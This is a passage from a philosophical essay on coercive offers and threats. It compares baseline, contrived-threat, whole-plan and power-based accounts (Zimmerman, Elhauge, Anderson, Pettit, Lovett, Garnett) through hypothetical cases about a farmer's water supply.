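Zimmerman answered that Q's preference should depend on Q's chances. Suppose a life on the mainland is worth 10 to Q, the stranded worker, and an attempt to sail there has an even chance of success and is worth nothing if it fails. Trying is then worth 5, so Q strongly prefers it to a factory job worth 1 but has no reason to prefer it to a job worth 5. By the same reasoning, trying to acquire all of society's wealth is worth very little, because nobody has much chance of succeeding. On this view, better terms from P also make the offer less coercive.

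This needs a qualification, because P can alter Q's chances. If the factory owner posts guards along the beach, Q's chance of escape may fall to one in twenty. Trying to escape is then worth only 0.5, less than the job, which is worth 1. P could then make the offer count as less coercive by blocking the escape more thoroughly, so the test has to use the chances Q would have had without the guards. The feasibility condition needs the same correction. If a kidnapper burns the only boat, Q has no feasible way home "when the offer is made", but feasibility should be judged as if he had not burned it.

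Zimmerman also strengthened the prevention condition by requiring that P stop Q from making or obtaining something better on Q's own or with other people's help. Stopping Q from taking things that P holds, for example by guarding a safe or a bank account, doesn't count. But if Q starts to build a boat out of unclaimed material on the beach and the innocent factory owner sends his men to smash it, the owner is now preventing Q from leaving, and his job offer becomes coercive.

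Zimmerman called Alexander's comparison with a world without P "pretty close to what I had in mind", but made two changes to it. The first concerns monopolies. Once P holds all of something, P can keep it from Q only by not giving it or by not letting Q take it, so the strengthened condition would never apply. Zimmerman therefore looked at how P became a monopolist. P prevents Q from having the thing if P acted to acquire the whole supply, but only exploits Q if the other supplies were destroyed or somebody gave P everything.

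The other change covers refusals. Suppose P built a factory and is about to sell it. P then learns that the buyer represents workers who want to run it as a cooperative, and backs out to keep them dependent on wages. The factory would not exist without P, so by Alexander's test P has not prevented anything. Zimmerman still counts the refusal as prevention, because P would have made the exchange in the normal course of events. He compares it to withholding food from an infant, which we call killing and not merely letting die.

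### Whether prevention is a moral idea

These changes deal with the university and the safe, but it is less clear that they avoid relying on morality. In the comparison with the infant, a nurse who stops feeding a baby kills it. Someone who has sent food to a distant village every month for ten years and then stops has also departed from the normal course of events, but few people would say he kills the villagers if they starve. The obvious difference is that the nurse has a duty to feed the baby.

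The stolen car suggests something similar. Without P, Q would have had no car to steal from P, so Alexander's test gives a non-moral reason to doubt that P coerces Q by taking it back. But suppose Q stole the car from P's sister. She asks P, the only person who can find it, to recover it, and she lets him offer it back to Q on the same terms. If P did not exist, Q would still be driving the car, so by the test P prevents Q from having it. Anyone who doubted that P coerced Q in the original case will probably doubt it here too. If so, the doubt came from the theft, not from what would have happened without P.

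The rule about monopolies avoids moral premises, but it has odd results. Under it, a speculator who corners the market in penicillin coerces the patients who need it. If he leaves his stock to his daughter and she charges the same price, she exploits patients but doesn't coerce them, because she received the stock as a gift.

A defender could accept a very broad definition of coercion and ask only how serious each case is. *Are Markets Coercive?* recommends this approach, judging seriousness by whether people have alternatives, whether vital interests are at stake and how widely power is dispersed. By those standards, the price of penicillin matters a great deal and the university's offer hardly matters. But the standards also treat the speculator and his daughter alike, so a defender who adopts them gives up Zimmerman's idea that it is "all-important" how Q came to be vulnerable.

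### Whether the offer does the coercing

The separate-wrongs reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, would place any coercion in the smashing of Q's boat and none in the later job offer. But if P smashed the boat and never offered a job, P would have kept Q on the island without coercing Q into any work. If P removed the life jacket and the boat stayed afloat, P would not have coerced Q into anything. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, makes the general point that people can be coerced only into things they do, and prevented only from things they don't do. The smashed boat explains why Q did not sail home, but we also need the offer to explain why Q is working in P's factory. The blocking therefore can't be the whole of the coercion, though this doesn't prove that "coercive" is the right word for the offer.

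### The cut pipe and the bought-up water

The account works well when P cuts Q's pipe. Q prefers ending at 6 to staying at 2, so P has made an offer. But Q would strongly prefer to be at 10 with the pipe intact, a feasible outcome that P has prevented. P's offer is therefore coercive, while the travelling plumber's identical offer is not, because the plumber blocked nothing. The account yields both results without settling who has a right to the water.

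In his reply to Alexander, Zimmerman required Q to strongly prefer the alternative both to the present situation and to the terms of the offer. This requirement causes trouble when P asks for little. Suppose the task leaves Q worse off by only 0.5. If P threatens to cut the pipe, Q can comply and be at 9.5 or refuse and fall to 2. That difference of 7.5 puts more pressure on Q than when the task left Q worse off by 4. If P cuts the pipe first, accepting still brings Q to 9.5. Having the pipe intact would be only 0.5 better, which is too little for Q to strongly prefer it, so by this test the offer is not coercive. P could again avoid coercing Q by doing the damage first, as long as P didn't ask for much. The canal owner who leaves Q worse off by 1 each year might avoid it in the same way. Zimmerman's original wording doesn't have this problem, because it compared the alternative only with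 Q's present situation.

The account also applies when P buys the water fairly. The landowner upstream would have gone on selling to Q, so by acquiring the whole supply, P prevents Q from having it, just as the speculator does with the penicillin. P coerces Q whether P announces the plan before buying, which is a threat, or afterward, which is a coercive offer. Someone whose family had always owned all the water would only be exploiting Q by asking for the same task. Neither Frankfurt's conditions nor a general duty to sell at a fair price could distinguish that owner from P.

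The drawback is that P seems to coerce Q even if P bought the water for an orchard and thought of the harvest only later. Zimmerman could exclude this case by requiring that P blocked the alternative in order to make Q vulnerable. He came to think that intention sometimes matters by considering two prosecutors who bring the same charge for different reasons, but he never decided whether it always does.

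### When the alternative decays by itself

In the created dependence case, P ends the free water and waits a week before naming the task, and the wait makes the proposal an offer. Whether the offer is coercive depends on whether P prevented something better, and there are two things P might have prevented.

One is a working well, which would put Q at 10. Nobody stopped Q from clearing out the silt, so P has not prevented Q from getting water by Q's own efforts. But Q would still have a working well in a world without P, so P did prevent it by Alexander's test. Zimmerman treated the two ideas as nearly the same, and they agree in the island cases, but here they lead to opposite conclusions.

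Alexander's test implies that P coerces Q, but it may also imply that the baker whose better bread closed the older bakery coerces her customers when she raises her prices. If we ask instead whether P blocked Q's own efforts, P coerces Q only by doing something more, such as hiring the valley's only well-digger to keep him busy or telling Q falsely that the well is poisoned. This second test gives us something definite to look for, but a patient P need not do either, because the well will fail if P just keeps supplying free water.

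P might also have prevented the free supply, which kept Q at 12. Zimmerman's rule about refusals could apply, since P stopped doing what P normally did. Zimmerman states the rule only for exchanges, and the water was a gift, but feeding an infant isn't an exchange either. If the rule extends to gifts, P can't escape the charge of coercion by waiting a week, because Q is at 2 as a result of P's earlier refusal. That would be an improvement on the expected baseline. But the rule would also cover a neighbour who stopped giving water away because her spring was failing, and who later sold Q some of what was left. Zimmerman was unsure whether P's reasons for departing from normal practice should matter, and without an answer we can't distinguish her case from P's.

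Garnett argues that a person can be under someone's active coercive control without being prevented from doing anything. If created dependence is such a case, Zimmerman's condition that coercion requires prevention is too strong.

By Zimmerman's measure, P isn't exploiting Q either. He suggests, roughly, that P exploits Q only if P gets much more than the least P would have accepted, while Q gets hardly more than the least Q would have accepted. Q, who is now at 2, would accept any task with a burden of less than 10 to get back water worth 12. The task's burden is only 4, so Q comes out 6 ahead, well above the least Q would have accepted. When criticising Lyons, Zimmerman noticed that the least a person will accept may change with circumstances, and here P's free water has changed it. If the well still worked, P's water would be worth only 2 more than Q's own, and Q would turn down the task.

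## Asking what the agent would have done with nothing to gain

If Q had had nothing to offer, the neighbour whose spring is failing would still have stopped giving Q free water, but P, who wants help with the harvest, would have continued. Several writers think this difference matters, and would compare P's proposal with what P would have done with nothing to gain from Q.

### Lyons's question and the two prosecutors

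Lyons included this idea in his formula for coercive offers, which Zimmerman quotes in full. For P's offer to Q to be coercive, Q must have reason to be reluctant to give P what P asks for. Q must also know either that Q has a right to the benefit from P on easier terms, or that P would have given it on easier terms if the chance to trade had not come up. The second alternative covers the college donor, who would have gone on giving if he had not seen a chance to change the admissions policy.

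The formula has two weaknesses when P prepares in advance. First, if P bought up the water only to trade it for the harvest, then without the chance to trade P would have had no water to give, but the landowner upstream would have sold it to Q. So we need to ask how Q would have fared, not what P would have handed over. Second, the formula requires Q to know of a claim to easier terms or a prospect of them. In a note, Lyons says that if Q wrongly believes there was neither, the offer may wrong Q without coercing Q. A neighbour who cuts the pipe and blames the frost would then not be coercing Q, because the lie keeps Q from knowing.

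Zimmerman raised a similar question with an example of two prosecutors. The first has a strong case against Q for trafficking in heroin and charges him. She then thinks of letting him plead guilty to possession if he gives evidence against his accomplices. The second thinks his case is weak on both charges, but knows that Q doesn't know this. He brings the trafficking charge to scare Q into pleading guilty to a lesser one. Q welcomes both offers, but Zimmerman thought only the second was coercive, because only the second prosecutor brought the charge to make Q vulnerable.

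Zimmerman noticed that the prosecutors also differ in that only the first would have brought the charge anyway. He thought we could learn this only from their intentions, so he took intention to be the important difference. But the second prosecutor is also exploiting Q's ignorance, which may explain some of our discomfort. Suppose instead that the case is strong but trivial, that the office prosecutes such cases only to extract testimony, and that Q's lawyer knows all this. The offer still looks coercive, so the deception probably isn't the whole explanation.

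### Contrived threats

In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, Elhauge (2016) tries to explain why courts uphold some agreements made under threat of a lawful act but not others. He argues that such a threat coerces only if it is contrived, meaning that P would not have done the act if P had been unable to make a threat. If P would have done it anyway, P is giving an uncontrived warning.

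Elhauge's leading example is *Alaska Packers' Association v Domenico* (1902). Some fishermen agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 plus two cents a salmon. Once there, they threatened to stop work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company had put $150,000 into a cannery and could not find other fishermen in time, so it agreed. The court refused to enforce the new terms. He argues that the fishermen would have kept working if they could not have made the threat, since by stopping they would have lost their wages and had to pay their own way home. If another firm in Alaska had offered them $90, however, they would have left even without being able to make the threat (assuming they could not pay damages), and telling the company so would have given it a chance to keep them.

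The argument depends on how P ranks the outcomes. Suppose P tells the farmer, "Do the task or I'll buy up your water." The task is worth 3 to P. Buying the water leaves P worse off by 1 if P has no use for it, or better off by 1 if P can use it.

| | Q | P, with no use for the water | P, with a use for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Q does the task | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| P buys the water | 2 | −1 | 1 |

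If P has no use for the water and we prevent the threat, P does nothing and Q stays at 10. If P has a use for it and we prevent P from speaking, P buys it and Q falls to 2, which leaves both worse off than if P had spoken. P also never needs a contrived threat to make a change that creates value overall. If the task were worth 5 to P, P could pay Q 4.5 to do it.

Elhauge adds that both parties to a contract would want courts to strike down contrived threats, because a company that expects such threats will pay less and invest less. This reason doesn't apply to neighbours who never had a contract, so for the farmer, the case for the rule rests mainly on protecting Q.

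In *Wolf v Marlton Corp* (1959), a couple who had agreed to buy a house in a new development decided to divorce and wanted their deposit back. They threatened to complete the purchase and resell to a buyer picked for being undesirable, which would lower the value of the developer's other plots. They were free to resell to anyone, but the court held that a purely malicious threat to do this would be wrongful. Elhauge points out that a couple who just wanted to sell would take the highest bid. The highest bidder might also have been undesirable, but the couple threatened to make this certain, and he counts that as contrived too. If they had truthfully told the developer there was an even chance of such a sale, that would have been a warning.

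Elhauge applies the same test to conditions that governments attach to benefits. Congress proposed to end states' existing funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, unless they expanded the programme. Elhauge argues that this was a contrived threat because Congress preferred the old programme to none.

Elhauge divides blackmail into two kinds. In the first, the blackmailer gains nothing by revealing the secret and so probably wouldn't have bothered to document it, which makes the threat contrived. In the second, someone such as an investigative reporter would have published anyway, so the threat is a warning, and a payment for silence may suit both sides. Elhauge thinks that voiding this deal protects other people, such as the public who would have learned of a crime. That reason applies to both kinds of blackmail, but only the first involves coercion, so the contrived-threat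 test doesn't solve all three puzzles by itself.

The test also does not show that a threat is wrong. The coach who threatens late players with laps would probably not make anyone run them if she could not announce the rule first. Her threat is therefore contrived, but few people would object to it. Elhauge sets aside cases in which P has a right to compel Q directly. He also requires that the threatened act leave Q significantly worse off, which excludes many bluffs in ordinary haggling.

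### Why preparing in advance doesn't help

Two other legal scholars, Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar, had proposed enforcing agreements that result from credible threats, meaning threats that P really would carry out. Elhauge objects that P can take steps to make a threat credible. A supplier who would lose money by breaking a contract can run up debts so that she could not pay damages, or let her costs rise until it no longer pays to perform. If she then threatens to break the contract unless she gets a higher price, the threat is credible because breaking it is now in her interest. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar make an exception for such steps. Elhauge doesn't need one, because the supplier would not have taken on the debts if she could not have used them to make a threat.

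The same reasoning applies when P buys the water for leverage, but we have to imagine that P knew before the purchase that there was nothing to gain. P would then not have bought the water, and Q would still be at 10. Imagining only that P can't speak on the day of the proposal isn't enough, because P already owns the water by then and Q stays at 2. P's proposal leaves Q at 6 or 2, both worse than 10, so it is a threat, whether P waits a day or a year to make it. We reach this result without finding that P violated any right.

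Asking about gain is also better than asking about threats. In Lyons's case, someone creates a need and waits for the victim to beg. Elhauge's definition doesn't strictly apply because nobody makes a threat, but that person would not have created the need if they had nothing to gain from it.

This comparison removes P's motive but not P, which avoids several problems with the absence baseline. A man who once pulled Q out of a river would still have done so, and would have no reason to shoot Q today. The neighbour who dug Q a canal would leave it open. A merchant with nothing to gain would not hand over any bread, so raising his prices only makes his offer worse.

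The case of the baker whose better bread closed the older bakery is harder, because she came to town only to make money from its customers. With nothing at all to gain, she would have stayed away and they would still be at 10, so her price rise would count as a threat. To avoid that result, we should remove only what she gains because customers have nowhere else to go. If she would have come for ordinary profits alone, the higher price is an offer. If she sold below cost until the other bakery closed, and would not have done so without the prospect of charging more later, the higher price is a threat. This seems close to the distinction people already make between hard competition and driving out a rival in order to overcharge.

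### The three versions

In each test version, the result now depends on why P acted. In the table, we assume that P would not have repaired the pipe or given away spare water out of kindness, except where noted.

| Version | Why P acted | Q's level if P could not gain from Q's need | P's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful worsening | To get the harvest in | 10 | Threat |
| Wrongful worsening | Out of spite | 2 | Offer |
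| Permissible worsening | To get the harvest in | 10 | Threat |
| Permissible worsening | To water an orchard | 2 | Offer |
| Created dependence | Gave the water as bait | 10 | Threat |
| Created dependence | Gave it out of kindness, stopped to get the harvest in | 12 | Threat |
| Created dependence | Gave it out of kindness, stopped because the spring was failing | 2 | Offer |

This baseline gives better results for created dependence than the earlier ones. P can't turn a threat into an offer by waiting a week, and the baseline doesn't treat the neighbour with the failing spring like someone who set a trap.

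If P cut the pipe because P hated Q, and only later thought of the harvest, then P would have cut it with nothing to gain, so the test counts the proposal to repair it as an offer, which is clearly wrong. Accidents cause a similar problem. A decent neighbour who broke the pipe by accident would have mended it for nothing, so she makes a threat if she now asks for the harvest in return, whereas a callous neighbour who would have left it broken makes an offer when she asks for the same thing.

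### Harm that P would have done anyway

Nozick's slave owner benefits in the same way, because he would keep beating the slave every day even if he had nothing to gain from it. When he proposes to skip a beating if the slave does a task, he is giving an uncontrived warning and making an offer.

Elhauge defends this kind of result against Nozick. He argues that a moral baseline makes a difference only when P would have done the immoral act anyway. If the law then stops P from proposing a deal, the immoral act will happen. If the act is bad enough, the law should punish it directly. Elhauge's theory covers only lawful acts, but that doesn't exclude the slave owner, since the law in slave societies often permitted such beatings.

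This is a good argument for letting the owner speak, since the slave would rather hear the proposal than be beaten without one, but it doesn't show that the slave acts freely. Lyons discusses promises to kidnappers in a note. Perhaps good people should keep such promises, because otherwise they couldn't use them to get their children back. Even so, he says, the promises would bind people despite being forced. So it can be useful to uphold a bargain that someone was coerced into.

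*Why coercion is wrong when it's wrong* gives a different definition, in which a threat announces an intention that the speaker did not have before announcing it. This also seems to imply that the owner isn't making a threat, because he already intended to beat the slave in the morning. Taken literally, this definition would be easier to get around than Elhauge's, because P could avoid making a threat by deciding a week in advance to leave the pipe broken until Q does the task.

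Lyons's formula handles the owner better, because the slave has a right not to be beaten, whatever the owner would have done. We could combine the two ideas as Nozick's rule did, but replace what Q can expect with what would have happened if P had nothing to gain:

baseline = the higher of what P owes Q and what Q would have had if P could not gain from Q's need.

The spiteful neighbour and the slave owner then both make threats, and so does P after buying the water for leverage. This brings back disputes about rights, but only when P would have done the harm anyway. If P acted for leverage, we can usually judge the case without settling those disputes.

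### Motives that are mixed, hidden or acquired

P may have more than one reason for buying the water. Suppose it costs 5, the harvest is worth 3 to P, and there will be enough water for both an orchard and Q. If watering the orchard is worth 3 to P, P would not have bought the water without the leverage over Q, so the threat is contrived. If watering the orchard is worth 6, P would have bought the water anyway, so the proposal is an offer, even if P was mostly looking forward to having power over Q. On Zimmerman's view, which depends on what P intended, the proposal might still be coercive.

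P may also hide the real reason. *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* (1996) argues that blackmail is puzzling because the law rarely considers people's motives for acting. Elhauge thinks his own test can largely avoid motives, because it depends only on what P would have done. But in practice, much of the evidence for that will concern P's motives.

Elhauge uses this difficulty to explain why contract law looks for an objective reason or a concrete benefit behind a threat. If the fishermen had been angry enough to leave at a loss, their threat would have been an uncontrived warning. But anger is easy to fake, and it is hard for a court to tell whether real anger would have outweighed the lost wages. He accepts that the rule will sometimes penalise people whose anger was sincere.

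Commercial reasons may be easier to fake than anger. P can plant a few trees and call them an orchard. If P planted them only for show, the purchase was still contrived, but Q would have trouble proving it. Elhauge cites a court that required a reason outside the control of the party who wants new terms. That requirement would rule out P's trees, but it would also rule out a real orchard.

P might even come to want to do the harm for its own sake. Elhauge describes a loan shark who becomes the kind of person who wants to punish people who don't pay, because this makes his threats more effective. Eventually he will kill a defaulter in secret, when it can't help his reputation. Other people work themselves into a rage for the same purpose. Elhauge asks whether they would have acquired the desire or the anger without the prospect of making threats. If not, the threats are still contrived.

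This works when one person deliberately cultivates a habit. But suppose P's grandfather wanted cheap labour, so he made it a family rule never to share water with anyone who didn't work for the family. P follows the rule out of respect for him, and would do so even at a loss. P would therefore still refuse Q with nothing to gain, so by this test P's proposal is an offer unless we also remove what the grandfather gained. Some habits have no such founder. People may pick them up by imitation, and keep them because those who have them do well. We could ask whether such a habit would have survived if it had never benefited those who had it, but this is much more speculative than asking whether some fishermen would have walked off the job.

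### Judging the preparation and the proposal as one plan

We could judge the preparation and the proposal together, as parts of one plan, instead of asking what P would have done. P may buy water and may set terms for selling it, but it doesn't follow that P may buy the water in order to use those terms to get the harvest in.

*The possibility of exchange* (Julius 2013) criticises coercion with a principle that applies to whole plans. As *On the moral objection to coercion* states it, I should not do something in order to get you to act unless I have good grounds to believe that it helps you act on reasons you have independently of me. The principle covers any act, not only proposals, so P violates it even before naming any terms, by buying the water to get Q's labour or by sending the first free delivery as bait.

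The principle seems too broad, because the coach gives her players a new reason to be on time and an employer gives people a reason to work. Julius recognises that it appears to rule out all exchange. His solution, roughly, is that a legitimate offer proposes a set of acts that, taken together, the two sides already have reason to perform. The travelling plumber's offer meets this condition, because Q's pipe is broken and the plumber's crop is waiting. P's offer might seem to meet it too once the pipe is cut, but P cut the pipe to give Q a reason to accept. If reasons that P created for this purpose don't count as independent of P, the principle rules out P's offer and allows the plumber's.

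*On the moral objection to coercion* rejects the principle because the principle has trouble allowing the coach's threat, and it explains the wrong differently. A coercer makes the victim responsible for whether the coercer behaves properly. The slave, for example, has to make sure his owner doesn't beat him. This can also happen when the threatened act is permissible. Suppose Red threatens to tell Gold's spouse about Gold's affair unless Gold pays him. Red may be entitled to tell, but he should decide based on whether the reasons for telling justify the pain he would cause, and he has instead made his decision depend on whether she pays. If he threatens to tell her spouse unless she confesses, he may still be acting on those reasons.

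Elhauge's test doesn't make this distinction. If Red would otherwise have kept quiet, his threat is contrived whether he asks for money or a confession. The reporter who would otherwise have published makes no contrived threat, although whether he publishes also depends on payment. The responsibility account therefore handles the slave owner better, and perhaps the reporter too. But it depends on P's conduct at the time of the proposal, so it treats a P who bought the water for leverage the same as a landowner who always had it.

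Judging the plan and asking what P would have done give different answers in two kinds of case. In one, P planned to use the water for leverage but would have bought it for the orchard anyway. The plan is objectionable, but it leaves Q no worse off. Judging the plan reveals a fault in P's attitude to Q, while asking what P would have done shows whether P's pursuit of leverage made Q worse off.

The other kind is more useful to a manipulator. Suppose P buys whatever the neighbours depend on, including their water, with no particular demand in mind, because power over people is often useful. Five years later P thinks of using the water to make Q bring in the harvest. P didn't buy it for that purpose, so Julius's principle, which concerns getting someone to do a particular thing, doesn't clearly apply to the purchase. But P would not have bought the water if power over the neighbours had been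 worthless, so P's proposal is still a threat when compared with what P would have done with nothing to gain.

People can also divide a plan between them. R buys up the water for leverage and sells it to P, at a price that reflects what the owner could make Q do. R never makes Q a proposal, and P has no part in R's purchase. To detect this arrangement, we have to ask what would have happened if nobody could have gained from Q's need. R would then have left the water alone, and Q would be at 10.

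Neither approach helps Q if P really bought the water for an orchard and noticed Q's need only later, even though Q depends on P just as much as if P had planned it.

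## Accounts of coercion that use no baseline

We could drop the comparison with a baseline so that our account also covers cases where P gained power over Q without planning to. Some philosophers try to settle whether P coerces Q by asking how hard Q's choice is, or how much P can do to Q, without first deciding what Q's situation should have been.

### Judging the pressure

Steiner saw that moving the baseline changes what a proposal is called but not the options Q faces. If coercion were just the pressure of those options, P would gain nothing by cutting the pipe before making the proposal.

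Joel Feinberg came close to this view in *Harm to Self* (1986). In his best-known example, a child will die without an expensive operation, and a millionaire offers to pay for it if the child's mother becomes his mistress. The millionaire did not make the child ill, and he gives the mother an option she did not have before. Feinberg agreed that this is an offer but thought it coerces her anyway, because she cannot bear the only alternative. He still used a baseline to tell offers from threats, but did not need one to decide who was coerced.

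On this view, the strength of the pressure depends on how Q ranks the options. Feinberg saw no reason to replace Q's own valuations with anyone else's when only Q's interests are at stake. He also thought the effect of the pressure varies with the legal purpose. The mother's consent may be voluntary enough to give the millionaire a defence in criminal law, but that doesn't settle whether a court should hold her to the bargain.

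By this standard P puts pressure on Q in all three test versions. The pressure is greatest in created dependence, where complying leaves Q 6 better off than refusing, compared with 4 in the other two. But the travelling plumber and a stranger who brings water in a drought put as much pressure on Q as P does. *Power Conferring Legal Rules as Coercive Offers?* (Tretyakov 2018) describes Feinberg's position as an equation of coercion and exploitation. On that position the manipulator coerces Q, but so does nearly everyone who finds Q in desperate need and asks for something in return for help.

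### The power behind a threat

In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) argues that philosophers since Nozick have focused on a side effect of coercion, the pressure it often puts on people's wills. Coercers can apply this pressure only because they have the power to stop others from doing a wide range of things. They can use that power directly, by killing, injuring or confining someone, or they can threaten to use it. Taking away food, shelter or tools can have a similar effect. On this approach, locking someone in a cell is a central case of coercion, although Nozick's conditions do not cover it. Anderson presents this as a return to an older view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces back as far as Aquinas.

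His earlier paper, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, explains why most other accounts need a baseline. Suppose someone desperately wants a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty*, and the owner asks an exorbitant price. In a sense, the owner has made a demand and threatened to keep the book. An account that looks only at the buyer's incentives needs a baseline to explain how this differs from robbery. An account that looks at the owner's power doesn't, because the owner can only keep one book from the buyer, whereas a gunman can stop his victim from doing anything ever again.

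Anderson also asks why a threat is credible. Suppose Smith says he will take a sledgehammer to Jones's car unless Jones pays him $50. Why doesn't Jones lock the car in a garage, hit back or call the police? And why would Smith bother to smash the car once Jones had refused? The answers depend on how much power each man has over the other, which Nozick's conditions mostly leave out. Relative power matters in the farmer's case too. If Q could mend the pipe in an afternoon, or cut P's pipe in return, P would gain little by cutting Q's.

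On this approach, the power behind a penalty matters more than its size. A private club may charge its members more for breaking a rule than a city charges for bad parking. But a member who doesn't care about the club can leave, while the state can impose heavier and heavier penalties on someone who doesn't pay. The same reasoning applies to the canal owner who let Q's canal silt up every year and sold back part of what Q lost. Each offer concerned only a few points, but the owner could ruin Q's farm at any time, so the approach still counts the offers as coercive when the demands are divided into small ones.

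Anderson's approach also covers permissible worsening. He lists water, along with food, land and employment, among the goods that a monopolist can use to coerce people. P need not have broken a duty or planned anything, because a coercer can create a difference in power or use one that already exists. So P coerces Q by using the water to get the harvest in, even if P bought the water for the orchard. The landowner who had always owned all the water would coerce Q by doing the same.

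Anderson adds the restriction that the weaker party must not be to blame for the difference in power. He compares digging a hole and pushing someone into it with finding someone who fell in through his own foolishness or bad luck. A rescuer may exploit the person in the hole, but Anderson thinks society has much less reason to worry about this than about people who build up power in order to use it.

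The restriction explains why the plumber seems different from P, since P caused Q's predicament and the plumber only came across it. But it is harder to apply to created dependence, because Q neglected the well. A patient P can say that Q was foolish and that P only stopped giving away water. One could answer that P caused this predicament too, gradually, by making the well seem unnecessary. That is convincing if P sent the free water to make Q dependent. If P sent it out of kindness, we must again ask why P acted and what Q should have foreseen.

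Anderson concedes that his approach cannot explain, without further moral premises, when coercion reduces people's responsibility for what they do. He suggests that it might do so because the state forbids people to coerce each other and undertakes to protect them, so it would be unfair to hold them to account for giving in when the state has failed to protect them. This is a good reason not to enforce Q's promise after P has cut the pipe. It is harder to apply when P has bought the water, because the state has not failed to stop the purchase. Its property law made the purchase possible, and its courts will protect it.

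### Power that P has not used

According to the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, P dominates Q if P can interfere in Q's choices at will and with impunity, even if P never does. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes for years, but only because the master lets him.

A neighbour who can safely cut Q's pipe whenever he wants therefore dominates Q even if he never cuts it and Q stays at 10. If he does cut the pipe and then makes a series of welcome offers, we don't have to work out whether those offers are really threats, because the objection is that he could reset Q's options at all. This seems to describe Lyons's dictator well. His subjects would have a complaint even if he returned all their liberties and asked for nothing, as long as he could take them away again.

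The view is less clear about offers made without prior interference. Garnett points out that Pettit does not regard an ordinary, refusable offer as interference, so someone poor enough to sell a kidney for $1,000 is not dominated merely because a buyer could make him that offer. The same reasoning may protect P once P has bought the water, since P can say that refusing to sell is just failing to make an offer. In *Republicanism* (1997) Pettit allowed that some refusals do interfere, such as a pharmacist's refusal, for no good reason, to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs. But he explained this by saying that the context fixes the baseline for judging whether an act worsens someone's choices. If the context includes local custom, P may be able to change the baseline by changing the custom.

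Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, gives a related account of what is wrong with coercion. He thinks people have a claim not to be under the power of someone over whom they don't have similar power. P has power over Q to the extent that P can change what Q does by trying to, and P has more power the less burdensome it is for P to try. He disagrees with Pettit about power that runs equally in both directions. On his view, two people in love may each be able to upend the other's life without either subordinating the other.

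An obvious objection to all such views is that they condemn people who have power and never misuse it. Lovett gives the example of a man who walks past you in a park with a gun under his coat. He could draw it and make you hand over your wallet, so he seems to have as much power over you as a mugger who has already drawn his gun. Yet only the second man has wronged you in the way muggers do.

He replies that the two men face different risks. To draw a gun, the first man would have to risk prison, being shot by somebody braver than you, and becoming a killer. These risks limit his power over you. The second man has already taken them, so he can now make you hand over your wallet, or dance, at almost no further risk. Lovett tests this with a case where making a threat carries no risk. A king who beheads people on a whim, and whom nobody dares to resist, tells his jester to be funny or die.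 The threat gives the king no power he did not already have, and Lovett thinks it adds little or nothing to the wrong he was already doing the jester.

This reply fits the cut pipe well, although Lovett doesn't discuss such cases. Before cutting the pipe, P has to reach it unseen and risk a lawsuit. Afterwards P has already taken those risks and can ask Q for the harvest, a new fence or a vote at the next village meeting. P has therefore subordinated Q by cutting the pipe, before making any proposal. It doesn't matter that Q welcomes the proposal. Lovett notes that people may also welcome a blackmailer's terms when the alternative is having their secret published, and he still thinks the blackmailer wrongs them as a mugger does.

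It is less clear how the reply applies to someone like the landowner upstream, who sold Q water at a fair price for years. If raising the price would have lost him his best customer, he had less power over Q than it seemed. If Q would have had to pay anything he asked, he had a great deal of power, and by Lovett's account Q had a complaint against him even though he never used it. Lovett suggests that unequal power can be less objectionable when outside controls, such as elections, limit it, or when whoever holds it has good character. The suggestion about character is hard to reconcile with Lovett's view that slavery is objectionable even under a wise and benevolent master. A rule that the landowner must sell to everyone at a posted price would surely protect Q better than the landowner's good nature.

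Lovett's account faces a more serious problem once P has all the power it needs. Suppose two neighbours each control all the water in their own valley. One sells it at cost, and the other sells it only to people who bring in his harvest. If either could ask for this work without losing anything, then by Lovett's reasoning about the king, the second does little or no further wrong by asking. Lovett holds that coercion is wrong because it creates unequal power, and he rejects the view, which he associates with Anderson, that it is wrong because it involves using such power. But the farmers in the second valley seem to have a complaint about how their neighbour uses his power that those in the first do not.

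### Coercion as a wrong and as a bad

Garnett's moral definition, on which P coerces Q only by proposing to violate a right, is one half of his theory. He thinks that people also use the word "coercion" for something that makes a life go worse, whether or not anybody has done wrong. A person suffers coercion in this second sense when someone else's will takes the place of their own. For cases in which P works through Q's options, Garnett gives three conditions, which come to roughly this:

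1. Q acts because Q believes that this is the only way to avoid something unacceptably bad.
2. P has acted to get Q to do it, either by helping to make that belief true or by giving Q a false one.
3. P's reasons for wanting Q to do it are not just Q's own reasons for doing it.

The third condition excludes a friend who gives Q a painkiller only to relieve Q's pain. If the friend also wants to test a new drug on Q, and Q doesn't share that aim, Q is subject to the friend's will as far as the test is concerned.

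None of the conditions refers to a baseline or requires a threat. Garnett's example of an offer that coerces in this sense is the offer to buy a kidney. The buyer did nothing to make the seller poor, but his offer made selling a kidney the seller's only way to avoid starving. If the buyer had offered a million dollars, the seller would have been just as coerced, though it would be hard to say that the buyer had exploited him.

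Conversely, someone can be coerced in the sense of being wronged without being coerced in the sense of being controlled. A customs official threatens to seize a rich traveller's necktie unless he pays a bribe of $100. The tie would cost $110 to replace, so the traveller pays. The official has wronged him, and he is entitled to his money back, but he could easily have let the tie go and was never under the official's control.

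The two concepts give different answers about the farmer. Coercion as a wrong gives the same results as the moral baseline. Coercion as a bad occurs in all three test versions, provided that Q finds life at 2 unacceptable. It can occur even if P proposes nothing. Garnett imagines someone who warns you that a bridge is unsafe, so you take another road. That person hasn't subjected you to their will, but they would have if they had sabotaged the bridge to make you change your route. Similarly, P could ruin Q's well without saying anything, so that Q had to come looking for work.

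But the plumber again meets the conditions as fully as P does. Garnett can accept this, because his second concept describes what is bad about Q's position and leaves the question of who has wronged Q to the first. This division is sensible and explains why people disagree so persistently about coercive offers. But to decide whether Q must keep a promise to P, we need the first concept, which P can still satisfy by buying the water fairly.

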